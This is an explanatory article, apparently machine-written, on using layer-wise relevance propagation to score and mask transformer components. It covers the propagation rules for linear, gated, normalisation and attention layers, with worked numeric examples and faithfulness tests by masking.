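# Layer-wise relevance propagation as a way to choose which parts of a transformer to mask

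## What relevance scores and masking are

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It works backwards through the layers from the output's value, splitting that value among the units and weights that produced it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to show which pixels led an image classifier to its decision. LRP also gives every internal part of the network a relevance score, so researchers can sort the parts by score and mask some of them, which means switching them off. In language models, they do this to shrink the model, isolate the parts behind one task, or remove an unwanted behaviour.

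### Inside a decoder transformer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token from the ones before it. This section follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) because the way it describes the model makes it easy to see the effect of removing a part.

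The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The embeddings are the initial value of the residual stream, a running total with one vector per token position. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embeddings and the outputs of all earlier layers. The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP).

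An attention layer moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head multiplies the stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three weight matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The match between one position's query and another's key sets how much of the other position's value the head copies over:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

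Here $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, and the softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying once, as textbooks usually describe the layer, is the same as letting each head add its own $h_i$ to the stream. Deleting one head therefore leaves the other heads in that layer unchanged and affects only later layers.

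A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are the neurons, and they typically number four times the stream's dimensions. Each neuron has a fixed vector of outgoing weights, and when the neuron is active, the layer adds that vector, scaled by the activation, to the stream. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Phi-1.5, a small language model. Given a prompt about where the ice bear lives, the model continues with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons is in layer 17, and its outgoing vector favours tokens such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing".

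After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream vector into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Nearly all the learned numbers in a transformer are in weight matrices that compute $y = Wx + b$. Each row of $W$ holds the weights that produce one entry of $y$, which makes rows convenient to count and remove. LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 32 blocks with seven matrices each. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,376,256 rows in those matrices, which exclude the embedding and the final vocabulary matrix.

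### Attribution and relevance

Attribution methods find out what in a network is responsible for its output. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) defines attribution for parts of the input, but the same idea extends to internal parts. LRP is an additive attribution method, which means its scores are meant to sum to the output they explain. Relevance is the share of that output that LRP assigns to a unit, weight or input. The output is chosen beforehand, and in a language model it is often the logit of one token. A neuron that matters for the "Arctic" logit may have nothing to do with the "desert" logit.

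A relevance score can be positive or negative. Suppose an output of 5 is the sum of two contributions, 8 and −3. The natural relevances are 8 for the first input, which raises the output, and −3 for the second, which lowers it. They sum to the output, 5. Bach and colleagues made this the defining constraint of LRP, called conservation, which requires the relevances in each layer to sum to the same total, from the output to the input.

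Conservation alone does not determine how much relevance each input gets. One could also split the 5 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions, which gives about 3.6 and 1.4. These scores still sum to 5, but they no longer show that the second input lowered the output. Bach and colleagues used a counterexample of this type to argue that a decomposition can satisfy conservation and still describe the prediction poorly. How informative the scores are depends on the propagation rule, the formula that splits a unit's relevance among its inputs.

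### Masking and selectors

A component is any part of the model that can be switched off: a single weight, a row of a weight matrix, a feed-forward neuron or an attention head. Masking sets a component to zero, or to some other fixed value, without retraining the model afterwards. To mask a row, Eswar and colleagues set all its weights and its bias to zero, which makes one output dimension zero and leaves the rest of the architecture unchanged. The older engineering term is pruning, but pruning often includes further training to repair the damage, which makes it harder to tell whether the parts were well chosen.

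The direct way to find out what a component does is to remove it and see how the output changes. The change from removing exactly one input or component is called its leave-one-out effect. If the logit for "Arctic" is 12 with a certain head and 9 without it, the head's leave-one-out effect on that logit is 3. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a field guide to explanation methods, describes a class of "perturbation-based" techniques that use this comparison.

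Measuring every row of LLaMA-3.1-8B by leave-one-out takes a lot of computation, because it requires at least one run of the model per row for each text. For 128 short texts, the number Eswar and colleagues use for scoring, that comes to about 176 million runs. Leave-one-out also doesn't directly measure the effect of removing two rows together, and there are nearly a trillion pairs of rows.

LRP avoids this by scoring all components at once. For each text, a forward pass computes the output and stores the activations. A single backward pass, which takes about as much compute as a backward pass in training, then computes a relevance score for every unit in every layer. For 128 texts, LRP needs 128 forward and 128 backward passes, regardless of the number of components.

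A scoring method used in this way, to decide which components to mask, is a selector. LRP has several competitors:

- Magnitude scores a component by the size of its weights and needs no data at all.
- Mean activation scores it by the typical size of its output, which takes forward passes only.
- Wanda multiplies a weight's size by the typical size of its input, also from forward passes.
- Integrated Gradients (IG) averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. Eswar and colleagues use 16 steps along that path, so it costs them 16 backward passes where LRP takes one.

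Magnitude, mean activation and Wanda don't measure effects on a particular output, so a large weight or a highly active neuron scores highly whether or not it contributes to predicting the token of interest. LRP and IG instead start from a chosen output and work back from it.

All of these except magnitude also depend on a reference set, the example texts on which the scores are computed and averaged. The choice of texts determines which behaviour the scores measure relevance to. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) use the same method with different reference sets for different purposes. They use general web text to find what the model can do without overall, and sentences that all pose the same grammatical problem to find what it needs for that problem. For an unwanted behaviour such as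 toxic replies, they use two sets, prompts that provoke it and ordinary text, and look for components that matter for the first and little for the second.

### Judging a selector by what removal does

A plausible list of important neurons may be wrong, and there is no ground truth to check it against. Researchers therefore usually judge relevance scores by intervening on the model. For masking, scores are faithful to the extent that they agree with the measured effect of removing or replacing the parts they score.

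For language models the effect is most often a change in perplexity. The model reads a text it did not see in training, and at each position one looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(t_n \mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Eswar and colleagues measured a perplexity of 16.5 on Wikipedia text for the unmasked LLaMA-3.2-1B, a smaller model from the same family as the one above. A model that spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would have a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, so a model with a higher perplexity than that does worse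 than random guessing.

The standard way to test a relevance ranking is to mask components in two opposite orders, least relevant first (LeRF) and most relevant first (MoRF). Suppose four heads have relevances of 6, 3, 1 and 0.5, and we mask two of them. LeRF removes the heads that scored 0.5 and 1, while MoRF removes those that scored 6 and 3. If perplexity rises from 10 to 11 in the LeRF run and from 10 to 200 in the MoRF run, the ranking has separated the dispensable heads from the vital ones. If both runs end near 80, the ranking is no better than a random order.

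In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed this kind of test for images. They use a heatmap to rank the regions of an image by importance, then perturb the regions in that order and track the classifier's score. Achtibat and colleagues do the same with the tokens of a prompt. They replace more and more tokens in each order, plot the model's confidence, and report the area between the two curves. Eswar and colleagues apply the test to rows inside the model instead of the input. They subtract the LeRF perplexity from the MoRF perplexity at a given share of masked rows.

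Using both orders addresses an old objection to removal tests. A network with parts missing is in a state that never occurred in training, and it may fail for that reason alone, however unimportant the parts are. Two runs that mask the same number of rows share much of this effect, and Eswar and colleagues argue that subtracting one result from the other cancels it. The subtraction can cancel only what the two runs share, and the effects may differ if one order takes its rows mostly from early layers and the other from late ones. They therefore also run controls that mask the same number of rows in each layer but pick the rows at random.

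A high score on such a test doesn't mean that the top-ranked components are the only mechanism behind an effect. Eswar and colleagues state that a selector that is faithful in their sense finds components whose removal is enough to produce the effect, and that quite different sets might produce the same effect.

### From image heatmaps to language models

In July 2015, Bach and colleagues intended LRP to let a human expert look at a heatmap and check whether the classifier had used sensible parts of the picture, and the internal scores were a by-product.

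According to Achtibat and colleagues, Ding and others first applied LRP to attention layers in 2017, in work on machine translation. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) then used LRP to rank the attention heads in each layer of a translation model, to understand which heads the model relies on when it processes the source sentence. They removed heads with a separate method, trainable gates that can close, so the work isn't quite an early case of pruning by LRP, though people sometimes cite it as one.

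*Pruning by Explaining*, which Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues posted in December 2019 and published in revised form in 2021, uses relevance itself as the criterion for removing parts of a network. The networks were image classifiers, and the motive was practical. Someone who needs only two of a network's ten output classes, or has too little data to retrain it after pruning, may want to know which parts to remove.

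Applying the idea properly to transformers required new propagation rules, and AttnLRP supplied a set of them in 2024. In 2025, Hatefi and colleagues applied relevance-based masking to individual weights of language models for the purposes described above. *CRANE* (2026) scores feed-forward neurons in multilingual models to find those that serve a particular language. Also in 2026, Eswar and colleagues checked whether selectors, including LRP, pick the right rows at all.

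### The assumption underneath

Every use of relevance for masking assumes that removing a component with little relevance does little harm. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) credits early LRP studies with showing this and builds on it. Yeom and colleagues reason that because relevance is conserved from layer to layer, a unit's score directly measures its contribution to the output, so a unit that contributes almost nothing should be safe to delete. Eswar and colleagues call the general version of this premise the selector-faithfulness assumption and warn that it "fails silently", because retraining a model around a badly chosen mask can still produce a respectable perplexity.

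The premise holds in a purely additive model, where relevance scores exactly match leave-one-out effects. In the earlier example, where two inputs contribute 8 and −3 to an output of 5, masking the first lowers the output by 8 and masking the second raises it by 3. Masking an input with zero relevance leaves the output unchanged.

Non-linear functions break the equality. For example, a neuron might output the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. With inputs of 2 and −3, it outputs zero. It contributes nothing to the final answer, so it has no relevance to pass back to either input. Yet masking the −3 makes the neuron output 2, which sends a new signal to later parts of the network. Relevance describes how the network produced its output before masking changed it. A real mask may also remove hundreds of thousands of rows at once, based on scores that LRP computed with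 all of them in place.

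## How relevance passes back through feed-forward layers

LRP starts the backward pass by setting the chosen logit's relevance to its own value and every other logit's relevance to zero. If the logit for "Arctic" is 12, there are 12 units of relevance to distribute. The starting point can also be a difference between two logits. To explain a choice between a singular and a plural verb, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the logit of the rejected form from the logit of the predicted one. Anything that raises both logits equally then cancels out, so the scores reflect only what favours one form over the other.

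Each type of operation on the way back has its own propagation rule.

### The basic rule for linear layers

A linear layer computes $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji} x_i + b_j$. This is already a sum, so the contribution of input $i$ to output $j$ is simply its activation times the weight, $W_{ji} x_i$. LRP divides the output's relevance $R_j$ in proportion to these contributions, and each input adds up what it receives from all the outputs it feeds:

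$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j}\, R_j$$

Suppose an output is the sum of two contributions, 8 and −3, and has a relevance of 10. Its value is 5, so the first input receives 8/5 of the 10, or 16, and the second receives −3/5 of it, or −6. If the output's relevance were −10, both inputs' signs would flip. An input that raises a unit that lowers the logit should have negative relevance.

The division causes trouble when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 8 and −7.9, the output is only 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into 80 and −79. The epsilon rule dampens this by adding a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$ so that it always moves the denominator away from zero:

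$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would halve the two scores to 40 and −39.5. They would then sum to 0.5, so the stabiliser would absorb half of the relevance. In practice $\varepsilon$ is far smaller than the outputs it stabilises, so it absorbs very little.

The gamma rule goes further and favours the contributions that agree with the output's sign. Write $c_{ji}$ for the contribution $W_{ji} x_i$ and $c_{ji}^+$ for the same number with negative values replaced by zero. For a positive output, the rule is

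$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ji} + \gamma\, c_{ji}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k c_{jk}^+}\, R_j$$

Julia-XAI's software documentation, *LRP Rule Overview*, lists a default $\gamma$ of 0.25. With that value, contributions of 8 and −3 become 10 and −3. An output with a relevance of 5 then passes back about 7.1 and −2.1, instead of the 8 and −3 it would pass back under the basic rule. As $\gamma$ grows, these scores approach 5 and 0.

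The gamma rule is meant to suppress the noise that builds up as relevance passes through many layers. Achtibat and colleagues found that it helps a great deal in vision transformers. On one model, switching from epsilon to gamma without changing how attention was treated raised the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves from 2.53 to 6.06. They saw no noise in language models, however, and use the epsilon rule for all linear layers there. This choice suits masking because the gamma rule moves scores away from the actual contributions.

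### What biases absorb

The bias $b_j$ is part of $z_j$ but doesn't belong to any input, so its share of the relevance isn't passed back any further. For example, if the contributions are 8 and −3 and the bias is 5, the output is 10. Given a relevance of 10, the inputs receive 8 and −3, and the bias absorbs 5. Bach and colleagues treat the bias as a weight from an extra neuron whose activation is always one, and the total relevance is conserved when that neuron is included. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes relevance as conserved except for the share that biases and stabilisers absorb.

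Achtibat and colleagues let biases in linear layers keep their share of the relevance, because passing all of it to the inputs has side effects. Suppose the contributions are 2 and −3 and the bias is 4, so the output is 3. Leaving the bias out of the denominator means dividing by −1, which splits a relevance of 3 into −6 and 9 and gives negative relevance to the input that raised the output. Sharing the bias's relevance equally among the inputs avoids this sign flip, but it can give relevance to an input whose value is zero. The next step back divides by that value, so the scores explode.

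Arras and colleagues use this issue to test for bugs. If one sets every bias in the model to zero and uses rules that conserve relevance everywhere else, the input relevances must sum exactly to the logit.

### Activation functions

The simplest non-linear function used in feed-forward layers is ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU and SiLU are similar but smoother. SiLU multiplies a value $z$ by $\sigma(z)$, a number between 0 and 1 that grows with $z$.

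An element-wise activation function has one input and one output, so relevance does not need to be divided among inputs. The identity rule assigns all of the output's relevance to the input. This conserves relevance exactly, but it does not account for how the function would respond to a different input.

### A network small enough to check by hand

These rules are enough to work through a network with two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and two hidden units:

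$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 1, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,x_1 + x_2) = 2, \qquad y = 3h_1 - h_2 = 1$$

The output $y$ starts with a relevance of 1. The hidden units contribute 3 and −2 to it, so those are their relevances.

The identity rule passes both values back through the ReLUs unchanged. Before its ReLU, $h_1$ is the sum of 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, so its relevance of 3 divides into 6 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$. The two inputs contribute 1 each to $h_2$, so its relevance of −2 divides into −1 for each. The relevance of $x_1$ is then 6 − 1 = 5, and that of $x_2$ is −3 − 1 = −4. The relevances at each level sum to 1.

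Setting each unit to zero in turn, and recomputing everything after it, gives the leave-one-out effects:

| Unit | Value | Relevance | $y$ without it | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| $h_2$ | 2 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | −4 | 5 | −4 |

Relevance equals effect for the hidden units, because $y$ is a weighted sum of them, but not for $x_1$. Removing $x_1$ lowers the sum inside $h_1$ from 1 to −1. If the network were linear, $h_1$ would contribute −3 to $y$, and $y$ would drop by the full 5. But the ReLU turns the negative sum into zero, so $h_1$ contributes nothing and $y$ drops by only 2. The score for $x_2$ happens to match its effect, because both sums stay positive when $x_2$ is removed.

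The mistake also affects the ranking. The relevance of $x_1$ is larger in magnitude than that of $x_2$, but removing $x_2$ changes the output twice as much as removing $x_1$.

Conservation holds throughout, but checking it does not reveal this, because it fixes only the total relevance. Zeroing both inputs lowers $y$ from 1 to 0, which matches the sum of their relevances. In a transformer, only the neurons in the last feed-forward layer are roughly comparable to $h_1$ and $h_2$, with little but a normalisation between them and the logits. Components in earlier layers are comparable to $x_1$ and $x_2$, because many non-linear steps separate them from the logits.

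### Gates

Many current models use a feed-forward layer that multiplies two sets of values together. *Prox* (2026) lists Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral among them. The layer has three matrices:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big( (W_{\text{up}}\, x) \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \big)$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each neuron's activation is a product $u \cdot h$, where $u$ comes from the "up" matrix and the gate $h$ scales $u$.

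Suppose $u = 2$ and $h = 3$, and their product, 6, has a relevance of 6. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole product, so there is no reason to give one more relevance than the other. The half rule gives each of them 3. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from Shapley values, a game theory method that averages what each player adds over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the players are the two factors, and both start at zero. The first to join adds nothing and the second adds 6, so each factor averages 3 over the two orders.

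Relevance passes back through the whole layer in four steps:

1. The epsilon rule takes it from the layer's output through $W_{\text{down}}$ to each product.
2. The half rule divides it between $u$ and $h$.
3. The identity rule takes the gate's half back through the SiLU.
4. The epsilon rule takes the two halves through $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$ to the layer's input, where they add up.

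An older alternative treats the gate as a constant and assigns all the relevance to $u$. This also conserves relevance, but it gives every row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ zero relevance, so a selector based on these scores would rank them all as dispensable. The half rule avoids that, though its scores still differ from the leave-one-out effects. Removing either $u$ or $h$ lowers the output by 6, while each has a relevance of 3. No rule that conserves relevance can match both effects, because they sum to 12 and the total relevance is only 6.

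### Residual additions

Adding a layer's output to the residual stream is a linear operation whose weights are all one, so the basic rule applies. If one entry of the stream is 4 and the layer adds −1, the new entry is 3. If that new entry has a relevance of 6, the old stream receives 8 and the layer receives −2.

The −2 then goes back through the layer's own weights to the stream vector that the 8 reached directly, where the two are added. Relevance can therefore bypass any layer that contributed little to the stream, and the part that enters a layer is the relevance of that layer's output as a whole.

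### Normalisation

Transformers also rescale the stream, usually just before each attention or feed-forward layer reads it. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides every entry by the root mean square of all $N$ entries:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_k x_k^2 + \delta}}$$

Here $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean, then divides by the standard deviation. Both normalizations also apply a learned scale, which causes no difficulty because it is linear.

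The obvious way to handle a non-linear function is to linearise it, which means replacing it with its tangent at the actual input and crediting each input with its slope times its value. For LayerNorm this destroys nearly all the relevance. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that the totals before and after are related by

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \delta}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

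Achtibat and colleagues put the loss of relevance at 99% for a variance of 1 and a $\delta$ of one millionth, but the formula gives 99.9999%. The loss is almost total because normalisation cancels any overall change of scale. If every entry of $x$ doubles, $y$ stays practically the same. The sum of slope times value over all the inputs measures how $y$ responds to a change of scale, so it must be close to zero.

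For example, suppose RMSNorm has two inputs, 1 and 7, and $\delta$ is ignored. The mean of the squares is 25, so the divisor is 5 and the normalised values are 0.2 and 1.4. Suppose also that the output is five times the second normalised value, or 7. Linearising gives the first input a relevance of −0.14 and the second 0.14. Both scores are small compared with the output's relevance of 7, and they sum to zero.

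Ali and colleagues avoid this by treating the divisor as a constant. Division by a fixed 5 is linear, so the second input keeps the full 7 and the first has zero. Achtibat and colleagues later derived the same rule by linearising the function at zero instead of at the actual input.

As a result, relevance omits any effect a component has through the divisor. In the example, zeroing the first input shrinks the divisor slightly and raises the output from 7 to about 7.07, even though that input's relevance is zero. Zeroing one entry among thousands hardly changes the divisor, but a mask that removes a large share of a model's rows could change it substantially.

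The normalisation rule clearly improves on linearising. Ali and colleagues tested it by starting from a text in which every token is a placeholder and restoring the real tokens in order of relevance. With a good ranking, the correct class's probability rises quickly. On a set of film-review sentences, the area under the probability curve was 0.847 when they linearised everything, 0.855 with a special rule for attention alone, 0.907 with the normalisation rule alone, and 0.908 with both. The normalisation rule beat the attention rule on all nine of their datasets. The test evaluates rankings of input tokens, so it supports using the rule for internal components only indirectly.

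Ali and colleagues also compared the total relevance at the input with the model's output for each example. With both rules, the two were close, apart from small gaps that they think come from biases. With plain linearisation on a digit-recognition model, the total relevance tended to fall as the output rose.

### Computing relevance as a modified gradient

Crediting each unit with its slope times its value is a well-known attribution method called Gradient×Input. For linear layers it gives the same scores as the basic rule. To see why, let $f$ be the chosen output and suppose that $R_j = z_j\, \partial f / \partial z_j$ holds at the layer's output. The chain rule gives the slope for input $i$, and multiplying by $x_i$ gives

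$$R_i = x_i \sum_j W_{ji}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j}\, R_j$$

This is the basic rule with $\varepsilon = 0$. ReLU has a slope of one wherever the neuron is active, so relevance passes through unchanged, and an inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on. Basic LRP and Gradient×Input are therefore identical in any network built only from linear layers and ReLUs, such as the small network above. Its output $y$ has slopes of 2.5 for $x_1$ and −4 for $x_2$, and multiplying them by the inputs, 2 and 1, gives 5 and −4 again.

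The other operations need a small change, in which the backward pass treats some factor of the function as a constant while the function's value stays the same. SiLU, for example, is $z \cdot \sigma(z)$. If the backward pass holds $\sigma(z)$ fixed, the slope is $\sigma(z)$, and the slope times the input $z$ equals the function's output, as the identity rule requires. The ordinary slope would pass on 127% of the relevance at $z = 1$ and only 27% at $z = -1$.

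*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists such rewritings for each part of a transformer. The table below leaves out attention and uses square brackets to mark what the backward pass treats as constant.

| Operation | Where the relevance goes | Form used in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | To inputs, by contribution | $Wx + b$ |
| Residual addition | To both terms, by contribution | $x + \mathrm{FFN}(x)$ |
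| ReLU | All to its input | $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ |
| SiLU | All to its input | $z \cdot [\sigma(z)]$ |
| Gate | Half to each factor | $\tfrac12 uh + [\tfrac12 uh]$ |
| RMSNorm | All to the matching entry | $x_i / [\text{divisor}]$ |

An ordinary gradient through the gate would assign the full product of $u$ and $h$ to each of them, doubling the relevance. Treating half of the product as a constant halves both slopes, which prevents the doubling.

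In PyTorch, `detach()` freezes a factor in this way. After one ordinary backward pass, the relevance of any input or internal neuron is its activation multiplied by its gradient. Ali and colleagues proposed this trick for attention and normalisation. Arras and colleagues report that early implementations left out the rule for activation functions in feed-forward layers. They proved that the trick reproduces each rule exactly, and extended it to AttnLRP.

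The modified gradient is also faster than computing every division explicitly. On Llama-3.2-1B, Arras and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.5 to 1.6 times over LXT, the existing AttnLRP library, which has since adopted the method. LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* explains that PyTorch already returns the right gradient for linear operations, so the code has to change only the non-linear ones. The linear layers also no longer need a stabiliser, because nothing is divided by $z_j$.

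The ordinary and modified gradients can give very different results for internal components. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used both to predict the effect of replacing a component's activation with its activation from a different prompt. They tested 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out who received an object. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.006 with the ordinary gradient and 0.956 with the modified one. These scores are for a feed-forward layer's whole output, and replacing an activation is gentler than zeroing it, so the result doesn't carry over directly to masking single neurons or rows.

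### Rules for every operation

Developers have to write the modified gradient into the code of each model family, and a new type of layer needs new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, December 2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to basic operations such as adding, multiplying and taking a mean. PyTorch records these operations in a computation graph during the forward pass so that it can compute gradients afterwards. DynamicLRP goes backward through that graph and applies the matching rule at each node.

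The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The slope of an addition is always one, so PyTorch doesn't keep the two numbers it added, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division, leaving a placeholder that Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues back through the graph until it finds a stored activation. It then recomputes the missing numbers from that activation, carries out the division, and passes the relevance along the path it has already covered.

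DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 nodes in 15 models, including every node of Llama-3.2-1B. On a vision transformer, it matched AttnLRP's faithfulness score and ran about 60% faster, but used two thirds more memory.

Coverage means that each node has a rule, but the scores still depend on which rule is used. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the two terms, which hides negative contributions. In the residual example, where the stream holds 4 and the layer adds −1, this would split a relevance of 6 into 4.8 for the stream and 1.2 for the layer, instead of 8 and −2.

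## How relevance passes back through attention

The feed-forward rules also handle most of an attention layer. The matrices that produce the queries, keys and values are linear, as is the output matrix $W_O$, so the epsilon rule applies to all four. What remains is the step in between, where a head compares queries with keys and mixes the values:

$$Z_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_r Q_{ir}K_{jr}, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(Z_{ij}), \qquad O_{ip} = \sum_j A_{ij}V_{jp}$$

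Here $Z_{ij}$ is the attention logit for query position $i$ and key position $j$, not a vocabulary logit from the end of the model. The index $r$ runs over the entries of a query or key vector, and $p$ over the entries of a value vector. CP-LRP and AttnLRP are two ways to send relevance back through this step, and the choice between them determines which parts of an attention layer get a score.

### Why attention is harder than a linear layer

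A linear layer's weights are fixed after training, so only its inputs change from one text to the next. An attention head also multiplies its values by weights, $A_{ij}$, but it computes these weights anew for each text, from the same residual stream that supplies the values. If a token contributes a lot to the head's output, the relevance could go to its value, or to the query and key that gave the value a large weight. The query and key affect the output only through a softmax, where raising one weight lowers all the others.

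Take one query over two tokens, with attention logits of 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If the values are single numbers, 2 and −1, the head's output is

$$0.731 \times 2 + 0.269 \times (-1) = 1.462 - 0.269 = 1.193$$

Suppose that the logits come from a query of 1 and keys of 1 and 0, and that the output's relevance equals its value, 1.193.

Plain Gradient×Input assigns too much relevance here. The two values receive 1.462 and −0.269, which add up to the output of 1.193. Raising the first attention logit moves weight towards the first token, so the output rises at a rate of $0.731 \times (2 - 1.193) = 0.590$. Gradient×Input therefore also assigns 0.590 to the query and 0.590 to the first key. The total is 2.373, almost twice the output.

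Ali and colleagues derived the size of this error for attention heads in general:

$$\sum R(\text{inputs}) = \sum_i R(O_i) + 2\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(Z, V)\cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial O_i}$$

The covariance runs over the tokens that position $i$ attends to, with the attention weights as probabilities. In the example it is 0.590, which accounts for the excess of 1.180. It would be zero if the tokens' attention logits and values were uncorrelated, which is unlikely because the model computes both from the same vectors. The error can have either sign, so Gradient×Input may overstate the relevance of some heads and understate that of others.

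### CP-LRP: holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues solve the problem by treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. The name CP-LRP, for conservative propagation, refers to this method. With $A$ fixed, $O = AV$ is an ordinary linear layer, and the basic rule applies:

$$R(V_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}V_{jp}}{O_{ip}}\, R(O_{ip})$$

In the example, the values get relevance scores of 1.462 and −0.269, which sum to the output's relevance of 1.193. The query and the keys get no relevance. The scores measure how much each value contributes to the head's output, given the head's attention pattern, but not what produced that pattern.

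Arras and colleagues call this rule "signal-take-all" and trace it back to recurrent networks, where a gate multiplies a signal and the signal receives all the relevance. Implementing it takes one `detach()` call on the attention weights. The backward pass then skips the softmax, queries and keys, which saves time. On a set of film-review sentences, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation with their attention and normalisation rules, compared with 0.017 seconds for plain Gradient×Input.

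Their experiments suggest that the attention rule helps reliably only when combined with the normalisation rule. In one test they removed parts of the input, least relevant first, and tracked the squared change in the model's output. Compared with Gradient×Input, the attention rule alone reduced this error on six of nine datasets and increased it on three. Adding it to the normalisation rule reduced the error on all nine, though often only slightly. On the film-review sentences, the error fell from 1.78 to 1.56.

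### AttnLRP: sharing relevance with the attention weights

Achtibat and colleagues object that holding the weights fixed leaves out part of the computation. AttnLRP therefore sends relevance through both factors of $AV$. They derive its rules by linearising each function with a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\, x_i + \tilde b_j$$

Here $J_{ji}$ is the derivative of output $j$ with respect to input $i$ at some reference point, and $\tilde b_j$ is the remainder after the linear part. Multiplying both sides by $R_j / f_j$ divides the relevance $R_j$ between the inputs and the remainder. Input $i$ receives $J_{ji}\,x_i R_j/f_j$, and the remainder receives $\tilde b_j R_j/f_j$.

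For a linear layer, the slopes are the weights and the remainder is the bias, so the expansion gives the basic rule. It also gives the basic rule for CP-LRP, because $AV$ is linear in $V$ when $A$ is held constant. For a non-linear function, the remainder isn't a parameter of the model. Achtibat and colleagues call it a hidden bias, which they eliminate for products and keep for the softmax.

#### Weights and values

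Each entry of a head's output is a sum of products $A_{ij}V_{jp}$, so layer-wise relevance propagation first divides the entry's relevance among these products in proportion to their size. It must then split each product's relevance between its two factors.

The slope of $AV$ with respect to $A$ is $V$, and its slope with respect to $V$ is $A$. Multiplying each slope by the matching input gives $AV$ both times, so the expansion at the actual input is

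$$AV = \underbrace{AV}_{\text{from } A} + \underbrace{AV}_{\text{from } V} + \tilde b, \qquad \tilde b = -AV$$

A product of two zeros is zero, so there is no default output for a bias to explain. Sharing $\tilde b$ equally between the factors leaves each with half of $AV$. Leaving it out and dividing by the remaining $2AV$ gives the same answer. This is the half rule from the feed-forward gates, reached by a different route. For a whole head, it reads

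$$R(V_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}V_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip}}R(O_{ip}), \qquad R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij}V_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip}}R(O_{ip})$$

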